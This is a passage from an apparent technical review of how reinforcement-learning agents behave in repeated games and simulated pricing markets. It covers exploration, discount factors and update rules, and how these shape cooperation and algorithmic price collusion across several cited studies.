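Both exponents contain B/α, so a lower learning rate or a larger batch makes both kinds of switch rarer without changing which is rarer. With the payoffs that Geng and colleagues simulated (R = 4, T = 2, P = 1, S = 0), the exponent for leaving cooperation is 64 times the exponent for leaving defection, so cooperation should dominate in the long run. Yet pairs that started out defecting and learned from large batches kept defecting throughout the simulation.

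These rates also depend on the spread of the payoffs, which determines how large the surprises are. Meylahn and Schäfer leave this spread out of their formula, arguing that the exploration rate is the same in every equilibrium. They acknowledge that the estimates may fluctuate more in one equilibrium than in another, and this may account for some of the formula's errors.

Before the main experiment, the researchers checked how long the starting tables affected behavior. They varied the learning rate α and the exploration rate ε from 0.01 to 0.20 and ran each combination from all ten starting tables. They treated the starting table as forgotten if, after 200 million periods, the time spent in each of the five strategies differed by less than five percentage points across all ten runs. Fast-learning pairs with high exploration rates passed this test, while slow-learning pairs with low exploration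 rates failed it. The exploration rate needed to pass was roughly proportional to δ/α, so halving the learning rate about doubled it.

This is why the main experiment used only rates of 0.1 and above. When both rates were 0.05, the formula's score fell to 0.85, and at 0.025 it fell to 0.82. Two pairs of slow learners with the same settings and payoffs can therefore cooperate for different shares of 200 million periods because they started with different estimates.

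High discount factors cause a similar problem. At δ = 0.85, many pairs stayed in one strategy for a long time before switching, so the measured shares depended heavily on when the switches occurred. Meylahn and Schäfer also note that the variance of the estimates grows in proportion to 1/(1 − δ), which is about 7 at δ = 0.85 and 100 at δ = 0.99. They left out discount factors above 0.85 for these reasons.

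That is a serious limit for pricing, because a seller that revised its price daily and discounted profits at 5% a year would use a δ of about 0.9999.

The mathematical results cover a different range of settings from the simulations. Meylahn and Schäfer prove that, if α is small enough, a pair of learners will keep returning to every combination of strategies in which each strategy is the best reply to some strategy. In the proof, exploring players can, by luck, act out any two strategies for long enough that each learns the best reply to what it has seen. The chance of this is tiny but positive, so over an unlimited time it happens again and again.

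In the worked game at δ = 0.65, the proof requires a learning rate below one in a million, but every simulation in the main experiment used a rate at least 100,000 times higher.

Returning to a strategy again and again also doesn't guarantee that the share of time spent in it settles down. The claim that it does is a conjecture, which the simulations support at the higher rates tested. The formula for δc rests on exact calculations of the gaps, but the step from gaps to shares of time rests on a plausible argument that was tested by simulation and not proved.

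### When random fluctuations help cooperation

Barfuss and Meylahn found that randomness in learning made win-stay, lose-shift more common. The shares playing always defect and grim trigger first rose and then fell, while the share playing win-stay, lose-shift kept growing. This pattern would be expected if pairs move into all three equilibria at random but leave win-stay, lose-shift least often. Barfuss and Meylahn proposed this explanation but had no formal theory of the fluctuations. The later comparison of gaps offers an approximate theory.

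It also implies that fluctuations favor whichever equilibrium is harder to leave, which need not be cooperation. Barfuss and Meylahn used discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, which make the loss from breaking cooperation large. In the worked game at δ = 0.65 and ε = 0.2, the same kind of fluctuations should move most pairs to defection.

Their other simulations show a trade-off between how much agents cooperate and how quickly cooperation emerges. They ran 1,000 pairs of agents for each combination of settings, with agents learning from batches of 1,000 to 10,000 rounds. An exploration rate of 0.3 led to little cooperation, while a rate of 0.03 made learning slower than intermediate rates did. Higher learning rates made cooperation emerge sooner but sometimes reduced its final level. Batch size had no consistent effect across the whole range. With suitable settings, batch learners reached high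 cooperation after about 100,000 rounds, compared with about a million for agents that updated after every round.

### Learning without random fluctuations

If nothing in the learning process is random, a pair of agents can't leave an equilibrium by chance, so its starting point can permanently affect how it behaves. *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, by Barfuss, Donges and Kurths, gives an example in which randomness is removed by assuming that agents gather infinitely many experiences before each update.

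The agents play a prisoner's dilemma that switches between two states. Defecting against a cooperator pays 10 in both states, while mutual cooperation pays only 3 or 4. Two players therefore do best by taking turns exploiting each other, one in the first state and the other in the second, which earns each an average of 5 per round. The game usually changes state after the players make different choices, which makes turn-taking easier.

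In one set of calculations, each agent began by cooperating with probability 0.51 in one state and 0.49 in the other, with the states reversed for its partner. The agents learned to defect when the discount factor was below a critical value and to take turns when it was above. In another set, both agents began with a probability of exactly 0.5 in both states, and they never came close to taking turns at any discount factor.

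Symmetry probably explains this. Two identical agents that start identically in a symmetric game, with no randomness, will always behave identically, so they can't take different roles. A difference of two percentage points is enough to separate them. For ordinary learners, chance would soon create such a difference, so the failure when starting from 0.5 is partly a product of the method. But it shows that a critical discount factor can depend on the starting point.

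The same researchers also found chaotic learning, in which tiny differences between starting points grow until the paths have nothing in common. They used a version of matching pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In their version, the players swap roles depending on what the first player does. Q-learners mostly settled down, except when a low discount factor combined with a high learning rate made them cycle. Actor-critic learners, which store their action probabilities separately from their value estimates, moved chaotically under most of the settings tested. Predicting the behavior of such a pair far ahead would require knowing the starting point almost perfectly, even if every setting were known.

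Exploration can remove this sensitivity. In *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied actor-critic learners in the same kind of game at δ = 0.95. Without exploration, changing the starting probabilities by 0.001 eventually led to a different path. They then added a reward for acting unpredictably, whose weight η (eta) acts as an exploration rate. At η = 0.1, all ten starting points they tried led to the same resting point, where both players chose each action half the time.

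They also studied a prisoner's dilemma in which any defection sends both players to a state that gives no reward and that they have a 5% chance of leaving each round. At δ = 0.9 and η = 0.5, about half the starting points led to cooperation. At η = 1.5, all of them did, because mutual defection was no longer a resting point. At η = 3 and above, the agents acted so randomly that cooperation weakened.

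More exploration can therefore help cooperation here, while in the repeated prisoner's dilemma it always raises the discount factor needed for cooperation to dominate. In the first case, agents that start out defecting can get stuck without random fluctuations, and exploration can free them. Meylahn and Schäfer instead consider runs long enough for pairs to leave every equilibrium many times, so their result depends on how exploration affects the stability of each equilibrium.

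Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) point out in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* that calculations without randomness can also miss how ordinary Q-learners behave. The earlier equations assume that agents update their estimates for all actions at every step. An ordinary Q-learner updates only the action it just took, so its estimate for a rarely chosen action can stay wrong for a very long time.

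They demonstrated this with two agents without memory in a prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. The agents had α = 0.01 and δ = 0.8 and chose higher-rated actions more often but still sometimes tried the others. In one run, they began by cooperating with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and soon cooperated almost all the time. Because they rarely defected, they had few chances to correct their low estimates for defecting. Cooperation still looked stable after a million rounds, but it collapsed after about two million, and the pair eventually began to oscillate without ever settling. Goll and colleagues calculated that, with these payoffs and this amount of exploration, such oscillations arise when δ is above about 0.75.

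## A pricing duopoly: learning rate, exploration decay and discounting

Most experiments in which pricing algorithms gradually stop exploring are modelled on *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). In that study, pairs of Q-learners set prices in a simulated market, with no instruction to collude. The study covered 10,000 combinations of the learning rate α and the exploration decay β, and at every combination the sellers' average profit ended up well above the competitive level.

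### The market and the learners

Two sellers each offer one product, which costs them 1 per unit. Customers respond to prices according to logit demand, a standard formula in which a seller that raises its price loses customers gradually. Seller 1's share of the customers is

e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1),

where the final 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. At the competitive price of 1.47, each seller serves 47% of customers and earns 0.223 a round. At the monopoly price of 1.925, each serves 36% and earns 0.338, while more than a quarter of customers buy nothing. The profit gain Δ places average profits on a scale where 0.223 counts as 0 and 0.338 as 1.

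Each seller picks one of 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97 and remembers both prices from the last round. That makes 225 states and a table of 3,375 estimates, one for each price in each state. The discount factor δ is 0.95. Each estimate starts at the value its price would have against a rival choosing at random. This suits the early rounds, when both sellers choose at random. Exploration then fades as e^(−βt).

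Calvano and colleagues tested 100 values of α from 0.025 to 0.25 and 100 values of β up to 0.00002, and ran 1,000 sessions for each pair. A session ended when neither seller's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all sessions reached that point.

### Profits across the grid

The average profit gain stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 over the whole grid, and Calvano and colleagues conclude that it isn't particularly sensitive to either setting. It was highest when both α and β were low, so that sellers changed their estimates slowly and explored for a long time. Lowering either setting too far reduced the gain.

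A tenfold change in the learning rate and a hundredfold change in the speed of exploration decay never brought the sellers close to competition. This result is the best evidence in the pricing literature against the idea that small changes in settings decide the outcome.

Profit changes little as prices approach the monopoly level, however, so a high Δ can occur at prices well below it. If both sellers charged one steady price, a Δ of 0.7 would correspond to a price of about 1.70 and a Δ of 0.9 to about 1.80. The first is halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price and the second is 72% of the way, a difference that would matter more to customers than to sellers.

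Other results from the same grid varied much more. The share of sessions in which both sellers settled on constant prices ranged from roughly 30% to nearly 100%, according to Calvano and colleagues' online appendix. The time to settle ranged from about 400,000 rounds to several million. Few sessions ended in a Nash equilibrium at the values of β where exploration faded fastest, and many more did where it lasted longer. Even out of equilibrium, sellers typically gave up less than 0.5% of the profit they could have earned against their rival's final strategy, and the average loss never exceeded 1.2% at any point of the grid.

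### Patience and the speed of learning

The discount factor had a much larger effect. With α = 0.15 and β = 0.000004, the profit gain fell from over 0.8 to 0.16 when Calvano and colleagues lowered δ from 0.95 to 0.35. The 0.16 figure overstates the remaining collusion, because the exact competitive price isn't among the 15 available, and two sellers that rounded it up would have a profit gain of about 0.12.

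In theory, the profit gain should fall once δ is too low to sustain collusion. Under grim trigger, sellers can sustain the monopoly price if δ is above about 0.4, because a seller that undercuts a rival charging that price earns about 0.41 instead of 0.338 for one round, then 0.223 in every later round. But in the simulations, the profit gain began to fall well before δ got that low. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents can fail to reach cooperation even when it would be an equilibrium.

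As δ fell below 0.35, the profit gain rose slightly again, although theory says that less patient sellers should collude less. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to the way δ enters the update rule. When a seller earns a steady profit π, its estimate settles at π/(1 − δ), so the newest profit is a fraction 1 − δ of the estimate. The update gives new information a weight of α, so the newest profit has an effective weight of α(1 − δ). With α = 0.15, this is 0.0075 at δ = 0.95, almost 0.1 at δ = 0.35 and 0.15 at δ = 0. Lowering δ therefore also makes the sellers learn faster, and fast learners forget too much while their rival is still exploring.

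Changing only δ therefore changes both the agents' patience and their speed of learning. If δ were lowered to 0.35, α would have to fall to about 0.012, half the lowest value on the grid, to keep the effective weight at 0.0075. The profit gain also declined when δ was very close to 1, where Q-learning is known to work poorly.

### Identical settings, different prices

At α = 0.15, β = 0.000004 and δ = 0.95, the average Δ was 0.85. The 1,000 sessions behind this average had the same settings and differed only in their random draws, yet they ended in several different patterns:

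| Final prices | Share of sessions | Average Δ | Share of these in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, the same for both sellers | 28% | 0.87 | 69% |
| Constant, but different for each seller | 37% | 0.86 | 66% |
| Repeating every two rounds | 24% | 0.85 | 29% |
| Repeating over three or more rounds | 12% | 0.79 | 3% |

About half of all sessions ended in equilibrium. Some of the others missed it only because the best price fell between two available prices. The two-round cycles may have the same cause, with sellers alternating around a price they couldn't choose. Calvano and colleagues think the longer cycles may show how hard it is to coordinate by trial and error.

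Even when both sellers settled on the same price, that price ranged from 1.62 to 1.97 across sessions. Someone who knew every setting could therefore predict the average profit well, but not the price a particular pair would charge.

In *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, Siegieda found even sharper divisions in a market where two Q-learners take turns changing their prices. The sellers have no costs and choose among seven prices from 0 to 1, with a monopoly price of 1/2. In 1,000 runs with identical settings, 25% of the pairs settled on the monopoly price, 42% on 1/3 and 3% on 2/3. The remaining 29.5% cycled endlessly, with the sellers undercutting each other until one raised its price again. Random exploration early in the run determined which pattern each pair reached.

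The average profit was 0.109, compared with 0.125 at the monopoly price and 0.061 under the most competitive equilibrium. That average describes none of the groups well. It also doesn't show what customers pay, because a pair earns the same profit at a price of 1/3 as at 2/3. At the higher price, customers' surplus (what the goods are worth to them minus what they pay) is only a quarter as large.

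### How the sellers respond to a price cut

High prices alone don't show that sellers are colluding in the strict sense. Sellers may keep prices high because a cut would provoke a costly response, or because they haven't discovered that a cut would raise their profits. Calvano and colleagues argue that the difference matters in practice, since firms would soon replace software that missed easy profits.

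To find out which explanation applied, the researchers waited until each session had settled and then forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. After that, both sellers followed their learned strategies again.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.78, the most common shared price, and earn 0.323 each. One seller can earn 0.355 for a round, a gain of 10%, by cutting its price to about 1.60. In the next round, its rival also cuts, to about 1.54. The first seller stays at about the same level, and each earns about 0.25. Prices typically climb back within five to seven rounds. Over the whole episode, the cut reduces the seller's discounted profits by 3% to 4%. More than 95% of the forced cuts were unprofitable.

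The sellers learned strategies like win-stay, lose-shift, which are more forgiving than grim trigger. In 92% of sessions, they returned to their usual prices from any of the 225 states. They never learned grim trigger, under which random exploration would have left them stuck at low prices.

Small cuts produced the most surprising response. After a forced cut from 1.78 to 1.74, both sellers dropped to about 1.55 in the next round. Calvano and colleagues see this as evidence of punishment, because sellers merely drifting back to their usual price would have no reason to move further from it first.

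### Learned punishment or a trace of exploration?

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, reject the inference from this price pattern to collusion. Studying the same algorithm in a market with only two prices, they show that strategies that aren't collusive can produce the same drop and recovery. In their simulations, a substantial share of the high prices did not come from collusive equilibria, and changing the algorithm's settings didn't solve the problem.

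Other critics attribute the high prices to exploration. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, study algorithms that operate batteries and argue that apparent collusion can result from imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategies. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, report that more thorough exploration can make such algorithms compete.

This is hard to reconcile with the grid, where slower decay meant more exploration, more sessions in equilibrium and, up to a point, higher profits. *Less than meets the eye* (Lambin, 2024) offers an explanation that depends on the sellers exploring at the same time and stopping at the same time, not on how long they explore.

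While both sellers explore, each learns the value of its prices against a rival that is also choosing at random. In this market, the best price against such a rival is 1.58, higher than the competitive price of 1.47. These estimates become inaccurate once the rival stops exploring, but a seller with a low learning rate corrects them slowly and, by then, rarely tries other prices. Lambin argues that sellers can therefore miss profitable price cuts and settle far above the competitive price.

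The first step of this account explains only part of the result. Two sellers that both charged 1.58 would have a Δ of about 0.4, so most of the rise to 0.85 must happen as exploration fades.

Lambin also considers the punishments spurious, and one pattern in Calvano and colleagues' data fits this view. The other seller responded to a forced price cut with an average price of roughly 1.5 to 1.6, regardless of the size of the cut or the price the pair had settled on. That is close to the best price against a rival choosing at random. A sudden cut puts the sellers in a state they last visited often when both were exploring, so the responding seller may be falling back on what it learned then.

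The same feature weakens another argument that the threat of punishment keeps prices high. Across the grid, Calvano and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between the profit gain and the harshness of the punishment, measured as the rival's percentage price cut. But if the rival drops to about the same price every time, pairs with higher prices will show larger percentage cuts whether or not the threat sustains those prices.

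Still, if a rival responds to a price cut with a low price, the cut is unprofitable however that response arose. A session in equilibrium remains in equilibrium even if the sellers learned their strategies by accident. How the response arose matters more to a regulator, because if the high prices don't depend on punishment, a test for punishment will miss some of the harm, and a rule against punishing rivals won't bring prices down.

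Sellers without memory provide a more direct test, since they can't punish anyone. Lambin reports that they also end up charging more than the competitive price in this market. In the appendix to the original experiment, Calvano and colleagues found a Δ of only 0.185 for such sellers, but they used a higher learning rate and an exploration rate that faded 25 times as fast as in the main case.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, also defended their interpretation against a finding by the economists Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, who had seen high prices among Q-learners that had no memory or cared only about current profits. They attributed those prices to how the sellers explored. The sellers started with very high estimates for every price and made no random choices, so they tried a new price only when the prices they had already tried had earned less than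 estimated.

Calvano and colleagues compared the two methods in a market where both sellers offer the same good. It costs 1 to supply, and customers pay up to 2. Sellers without memory that started from high estimates ended up charging well above cost. Sellers that started from neutral estimates and explored at random almost always chose 1.07, the lowest available price above cost.

They then gave the sellers a memory of one round. With high starting estimates, prices stayed high even when δ was close to zero. With random exploration, prices were competitive at low δ, and profits rose above 80% of the monopoly level only when δ was high. Forced price cuts led to punishment with random exploration, but not among impatient sellers with high starting estimates.

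The experiment shows that initial values and exploration can change the outcome from competition to high prices in the same market. It is only a partial answer to Lambin's account, which concerns sellers that do explore at random. The results for different values of δ count against that account, because prices left over from exploration shouldn't depend on how patient the sellers are. But a lower δ also speeds up learning, and slow learning is part of Lambin's explanation, so these results can't settle the question.

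Epivent and Lambin pointed out that the sellers punish a rival for raising its price as well as for cutting it. In their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues reply that grim trigger would also punish price increases, but they agree that it's odd for sellers to learn this by trial and error, and they leave the puzzle open.

### How long learning takes

At the midpoint of the grid, the sellers needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle. If they changed their prices once an hour, that would take 97 years. *Algorithmic Collusion: Insights from Deep Learning* puts the time at more than three years even with 30 changes an hour, the most that Amazon's software interface allowed in 2020.

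In the version of *Artificial Collusion* published in 2026, den Boer and colleagues argue that Q-learners can reach collusive equilibria only over time scales too long to matter to the firm's own objective. The arithmetic supports them, since at δ = 0.95 a profit 90 rounds away is worth less than 1% of the same profit today, and one 850,000 rounds away is worth practically nothing. A seller that valued profits this way would have no reason to accept a long period of costly exploration. A seller that discounted profits at a normal annual rate would need a δ much closer to 1, where Q-learning performs worse.

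Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer two partial answers. Profits start to rise well before the strategies settle, and firms could train their algorithms in simulations before using them. The second has a drawback, because the sellers' coordination was mostly specific to their partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained sellers with new partners, Δ fell at first to about 0.2.

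More advanced algorithms learn faster. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) placed soft actor-critic learners in the same market. These agents use neural networks for both their value estimates and their pricing rule, so one experience also changes their estimates for similar prices. They adjust their own exploration and maximize average profit without a discount factor. Some pairs reached collusion within 50,000 rounds, which would still take about six years at one price an hour.

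The faster learning came with weaker and less reliable collusion. Over 100 runs, Δ ranged from 0.1 to 0.6 and averaged about 0.3. Frick reports a Δ of 0.4 for choosing prices at random, so the average pair did worse than random pricing. Only 36% of the price cuts he tested were unprofitable, though the profitable ones usually gained the seller very little. High profits and punishment still appeared when he changed the algorithm's settings, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The changes mainly affected the share of runs in which punishment was strong enough to deter a price cut.

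For comparison, Frick cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Profit margins rose by almost a third over roughly two years when nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms. That is faster than any of the hourly simulations that led to punishment, but the study can't show whether the stations' software learned in a similar way.

den Boer and colleagues also object that the simulated sellers have too much in common. They use the same algorithm with the same settings and available prices, and they start at the same moment. In a real market, they argue, this degree of synchronization would suggest an explicit agreement.

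The sellers' settings don't have to match exactly. In their appendix, Calvano and colleagues gave one seller a learning rate a third of its rival's or twice as high, or made its exploration fade half as fast or twice as fast. Δ stayed between 0.77 and 0.82. But *Beyond Human Intervention* concludes that when firms initialize their agents differently, it is difficult for all of them to earn high profits unless they share a pretrained algorithm or agree on settings.

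### What the grid leaves out

The finding that α and β hardly matter applies to Q-learners that explore widely, reduce their exploration together and eventually stop exploring. Calvano and colleagues chose their grid of α and β values with wide exploration in mind. Even with the fastest decay, random exploration alone visits each entry in the Q-table four times on average, which they describe as barely enough. After four updates at the lowest learning rate, the starting value still has 90% of the weight in an estimate.

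Other parts of the design changed profits more than α and β did. These results come from the case with α = 0.15 and β = 0.000004:

| Change | Δ | Sessions in which a price cut did not pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 94% |
| Starting estimates assume that the rival charges the competitive price | 0.73 | 92% |
| Very high starting estimates and no random exploration | 0.98 | 95% |
| Lowest available price moved to just below cost | 0.61 | 94% |
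| 100 available prices instead of 15 | 0.70 | 99% |
| Memory of two rounds instead of one | 0.57 | 44% |

The range of available prices affects the sellers' profits. In the main experiment, the lowest price is just below the competitive one, so sellers that choose at random charge high prices on average. When the range extends down to cost, both sellers start from lower prices and end up with lower profits. This is consistent with Lambin's argument that early exploration affects the final price.

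The result for longer memory shows that the effect of a given β depends on the size of the table. Remembering two rounds instead of one increases the table from 3,375 entries to about 760,000. With β unchanged, the sellers make the same number of random choices but spread them over 225 times as many entries. The lower profit may therefore be due as much to too little exploration as to the longer memory itself.

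With most β values in the grid, exploration would also last longer than a firm could wait. A seller that changed its price once an hour would need a β of about 0.0005, 26 times the highest value tested, to bring its exploration rate below 1% within a year. The seller would then make only about 1,900 random choices, too few to try every entry even once. A seller that changed its price 30 times an hour could meet the same deadline with a β of 0.0000175, just below the highest value tested.

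The grid also contains no sellers that keep exploring at a constant rate. Meylahn and Schäfer's formula roughly predicts how they would behave in a market with only two prices. If those are the competitive and monopoly prices, the critical discount factor is 1.18 even with almost no exploration, so sellers should spend most of their time at the competitive price.

If the higher price is 1.78 instead, a seller gains less by undercutting and loses less when undercut. The critical discount factor then falls to 0.73 with almost no exploration, and reaches 0.95 when the exploration rate is about 0.1. So sellers with δ = 0.95 may be able to keep prices high while still exploring, but exploration would have to be rare. This is only an extrapolation, since Meylahn and Schäfer tested their formula for discount factors up to 0.85, and sellers with 15 prices can use strategies that don't exist with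 two.

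## What a pricing algorithm updates and when it moves

The sellers in Calvano and colleagues' grid differed in their learning rates and exploration, but they all followed the same two rules. After each round, a seller revised only its estimate for the price it had just charged, and both sellers then set new prices simultaneously. Changing either rule can lower prices from near the monopoly level to the competitive level.

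### Learning from prices a seller did not charge

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) tested the first rule in a market where two sellers offer the same product, which costs them 2 per unit. Customers buy one unit a round from the cheaper seller if its price is at most 10. If the prices match, the sellers split the sale. The monopoly price is therefore 10. The sellers choose from 100 prices, and the competitive price among these is 2.03 or 2.13.

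The sellers have no memory, and their discount factor δ is 0, so they give no weight to future profit. Their learning rate is 0.1, and they make no random choices. They try new prices only because their starting estimates, between 10 and 20, are above the largest possible profit of 8.

Asker and colleagues compared three update rules over 100 runs each:

- Sellers that revised only the estimate for the price they had charged, like ordinary Q-learners, ended at prices between 5.06 and 10, with a median of 8.34.
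- Sellers that saw their rival's price and knew the demand could calculate what every other price would have earned, so they revised all 100 estimates each round. They settled at 2.13 in every run, after about 105 rounds.
- Sellers that knew only that a higher price never sells more units used this to correct impossible estimates. Their median price was 2.13 and their highest was 3.84.

Counterfactual updating means calculating what another price would have earned. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) reports that prices also fall to 2.13 when only one of the two sellers uses it.

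### How an untested estimate keeps prices high

The widget merchants from the first section, here called Alice and Bob, illustrate this. Each earns $200 if both charge $6 and $150 if both charge $5. If only one charges $5, that merchant earns $300 and the other earns nothing.

Suppose both algorithms start with estimates of 210 for charging $5 and 208 for charging $6, with α = 0.1. In the first round, both charge $5 and each earn $150, which lowers the $5 estimate to 204. They then charge $6 for seven rounds, until the $6 estimate falls to 203.8. Since that is below 204, both charge $5 again, and the $5 estimate falls to 198.6. From then on they always charge $6, because earning $200 every round keeps the $6 estimate from falling below 200.

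The estimate of 198.6 is far too low. With Bob at $6, Alice would earn $300 by charging $5. She never finds out, because Bob was also charging $5 both times she tried it. Bob can't be deterring her from cutting her price, because he has no memory of her prices and so couldn't respond to a cut.

Counterfactual updating corrects the error in one round. Alice charges $6, calculates that $5 would have earned $300, and raises its estimate for $5 to 208.7, above the 203.4 for $6. Bob does the same, so both switch to $5. Each then calculates that $6 would have earned nothing and stays at $5.

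Knowing only that higher prices never sell more units wouldn't help Alice here. If she sells 50 widgets at $6, she can infer she would sell at least 50 at $5 and earn at least $150, so she has no reason to raise an estimate of 198.6. In the market with 100 prices, this rule works mainly by lowering the inflated starting estimates for high prices. Asker and colleagues found that it had a weaker effect when customers didn't all buy from the cheaper seller.

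Real runs take longer than this example because the two sellers start with different estimates and have to arrive at the same price. In one run, both charged 8.89 on 22 occasions before settling there in round 1,645. Matching is presumably harder with more sellers, which would help explain why competition returned as sellers were added. Without counterfactuals, every run with two sellers ended above the competitive level, compared with 72% of runs with three sellers, 20% with four and 0.1% with ten.

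### Coupling between sellers that explore

If the merchants sometimes choose a price at random, Alice will eventually charge $5 while Bob charges $6. Suppose this happens after the estimate for $6 has settled at 200, with the estimate for $5 still at 198.6. The update rule then gives the following path if neither makes another random choice:

| Round | Alice charges | Bob charges | Alice's estimates afterwards ($5, $6) | Bob's estimates afterwards ($5, $6) |
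|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5, at random | $6 | 208.7, 200 | 198.6, 180 |
| 2 | $5 | $5 | 202.9, 200 | 193.7, 180 |
| 3 | $5 | $5 | 197.6, 200 | 189.4, 180 |
| 4 | $6 | $5 | 197.6, 180 | 200.4, 180 |
| 5 to 9 | $5 | $5 | 178.1, 180 | 179.8, 180 |
| 10 | $6 | $6 | 178.1, 182 | 179.8, 182 |

After Alice cuts her price, Bob cuts his only because $6 has just earned him nothing, and both later return to $6 because $5 keeps earning them only $150. To an observer, this looks like punishment, since Bob's cut follows Alice's, both prices later recover, and Alice loses money by cutting. She earns $1,350 over the first nine rounds instead of $1,800.

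Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*. The merchants explore independently, but their estimates become correlated because each one's profit depends on both prices. While both charge $5, each learns what that price earns against a rival that also charges $5. Their estimates for $6 still come mostly from when both charged $6, so each merchant's estimate for $6 eventually exceeds its estimate for $5, at nearly the same time for both.

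This happens because the sellers update one estimate more often than the other. With two prices and ε = 0.1, a seller updates the estimate for its preferred price 19 times as often as the estimate for the other price. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that algorithms that update all their estimates at the same speed avoid this trap. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports that their proof of coupling covers moderate values of ε when both players explore at the same rate. Under these conditions, phases of cooperation and defection alternate.

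The merchants charge the high price because they misjudge how profitable a lower one would be, and either could gain immediately by undercutting the other. This isn't collusion in the strict sense, since neither merchant remembers past prices.

### How long coupling lasts

In the example, the merchants return to $6 because their estimates of what it earns never fall below 150, the least that $5 can earn. If bad luck pushes either merchant's estimate below 150, both end up at $5. They then stay there at least until they happen to try $6 in the same round.

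*Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) proves that something like this always happens eventually in a class of games where the seller with the higher price loses the whole market. If sellers without memory keep exploring at a constant but very low rate, they spend nearly all their time at the competitive price in the long run. This result is compatible with Banchio and Mantegazza's because the two proofs make different simplifying assumptions. Banchio and Mantegazza let the learning rate shrink toward zero, which averages out runs of bad luck, while Xu and Zhao keep the learning rate fixed and make exploration rare.

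Reaching the competitive price can take an extremely long time. In Xu and Zhao's simulations, the time needed grew faster than exponentially as δ rose. They attribute the delay to exploration. Random tries of low prices raise the estimates for those prices above what they can earn once both sellers charge them. The sellers then repeatedly stop undercutting each other and jump back to higher prices. When Xu and Zhao stopped at least one seller from making unprofitable tries, prices became competitive within a manageable time.

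The learning rate α has no consistent effect on this delay. At high discount factors, raising α first shortens the time to competition, then lengthens it, then shortens it again. A designer who tested only two learning rates could therefore conclude either that faster learning speeds up competition or that it delays it.

Asker and colleagues also found that random exploration only partly solved the problem. Their sellers explored at a declining rate for 10,000 rounds and then stopped exploring. The median price was 8.03 with the least exploration. It was 4.15, about twice the competitive price, with the most exploration, where sellers were still choosing at random in 40% of rounds when exploration stopped.

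The high starting estimates can't explain that remaining gap. With the most exploration, sellers had tried every price at least 48 times, which at α = 0.1 leaves a starting estimate with less than 1% of its original weight. More likely, as Lambin argued for the pricing duopoly, estimates learned while a rival is exploring become outdated when the rival stops. But random exploration did bring the prices of Calvano and colleagues' memoryless sellers close to cost, so the amount and timing of exploration matter as well as the update rule.

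### When sellers value the future

Counterfactual updating works less well once sellers remember the last round's prices and care about later profits. Asker and colleagues repeated their experiment with δ = 0.95 and 25 available prices, of which 2.09 and 2.51 are competitive. These are the median final prices:

| Sellers | Revise only the charged price | Calculate what every price would have earned |
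|---|---|---|
| Two, δ = 0, no memory | 8.34 | 2.13 |
| Two, δ = 0.95, memory of one round | 10.00 | 6.25 |
| The same, with random exploration at first | 9.58 | 4.59 |
| Three, δ = 0.95, memory of one round | 9.17 | 3.34 |

The sellers in the right-hand column can calculate exactly what a different price would have earned in the current round. But with δ = 0.95, later earnings also matter, and the sellers take those from their estimates for the state that follows a price cut. If they rarely or never visit that state, the estimates still depend on the starting values or on a few random tries. Low estimates make a price cut look unprofitable.

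The resulting behavior can be identical to collusion in the strict sense. If the rival's estimates happen to favor a low price after a price cut, the rival will respond to the cut with a low price, just as a firm carrying out a threat would.

Asker and colleagues tested sellers that remembered past prices but had a δ of 0. When these sellers updated only the price they charged, the median price was 8.75, close to the 8.34 for sellers without memory. A large part of the price increase in this market therefore doesn't depend on sellers expecting punishment. Knowing that higher prices never sell more units lowered prices less when δ was 0.95, to a median of 7.50.

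### Whether rivals move at the same moment

Asker and colleagues use "asynchronous updating" to mean that a seller revises only its estimate for the price it charged. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, use "asynchronous" to mean that sellers change their prices at different moments. A seller can be asynchronous in either sense without the other.

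Conjeaud and colleagues let each seller change its price at random times in a logit market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. Whenever one seller changes its price, the other does so at the same moment with probability q. At q = 1 they always move together, and at q = 0 they move independently.

The first experiment used sellers without memory, 20 possible prices, α = 0.1 and constant exploration. It averaged profits over 100 runs for each combination of q and ε. Raising q increased profits, which were close to the competitive level at q = 0.

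Coupling requires both sellers to return to the high price together. In the widget example, both merchants' estimates for $5 fell below 180 in round 9, and they moved to $6 in round 10. If only Alice had been able to move, she would have earned nothing, and her estimate for $6 would have fallen to 162. A second failed attempt would have lowered it to 145.8, and she would have had no reason to try again.

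Conjeaud and colleagues tested this explanation by changing q during a run with two prices and ε = 0.2. For 100,000 updates, the sellers moved together and alternated between high and low prices. When the researchers then set q to 0, the estimates declined and the sellers charged the low price most of the time. The researchers show only one run, but it matches what the explanation predicts.

The exploration rate, ε, had a less regular effect. Raising it from a low level reduced profits, as expected if exploration disrupts coupling. Raising it further increased profits again because random prices are profitable on average in this kind of market, as Frick also found. High average profits among sellers that explore heavily may therefore come from random pricing rather than from what the sellers have learned.

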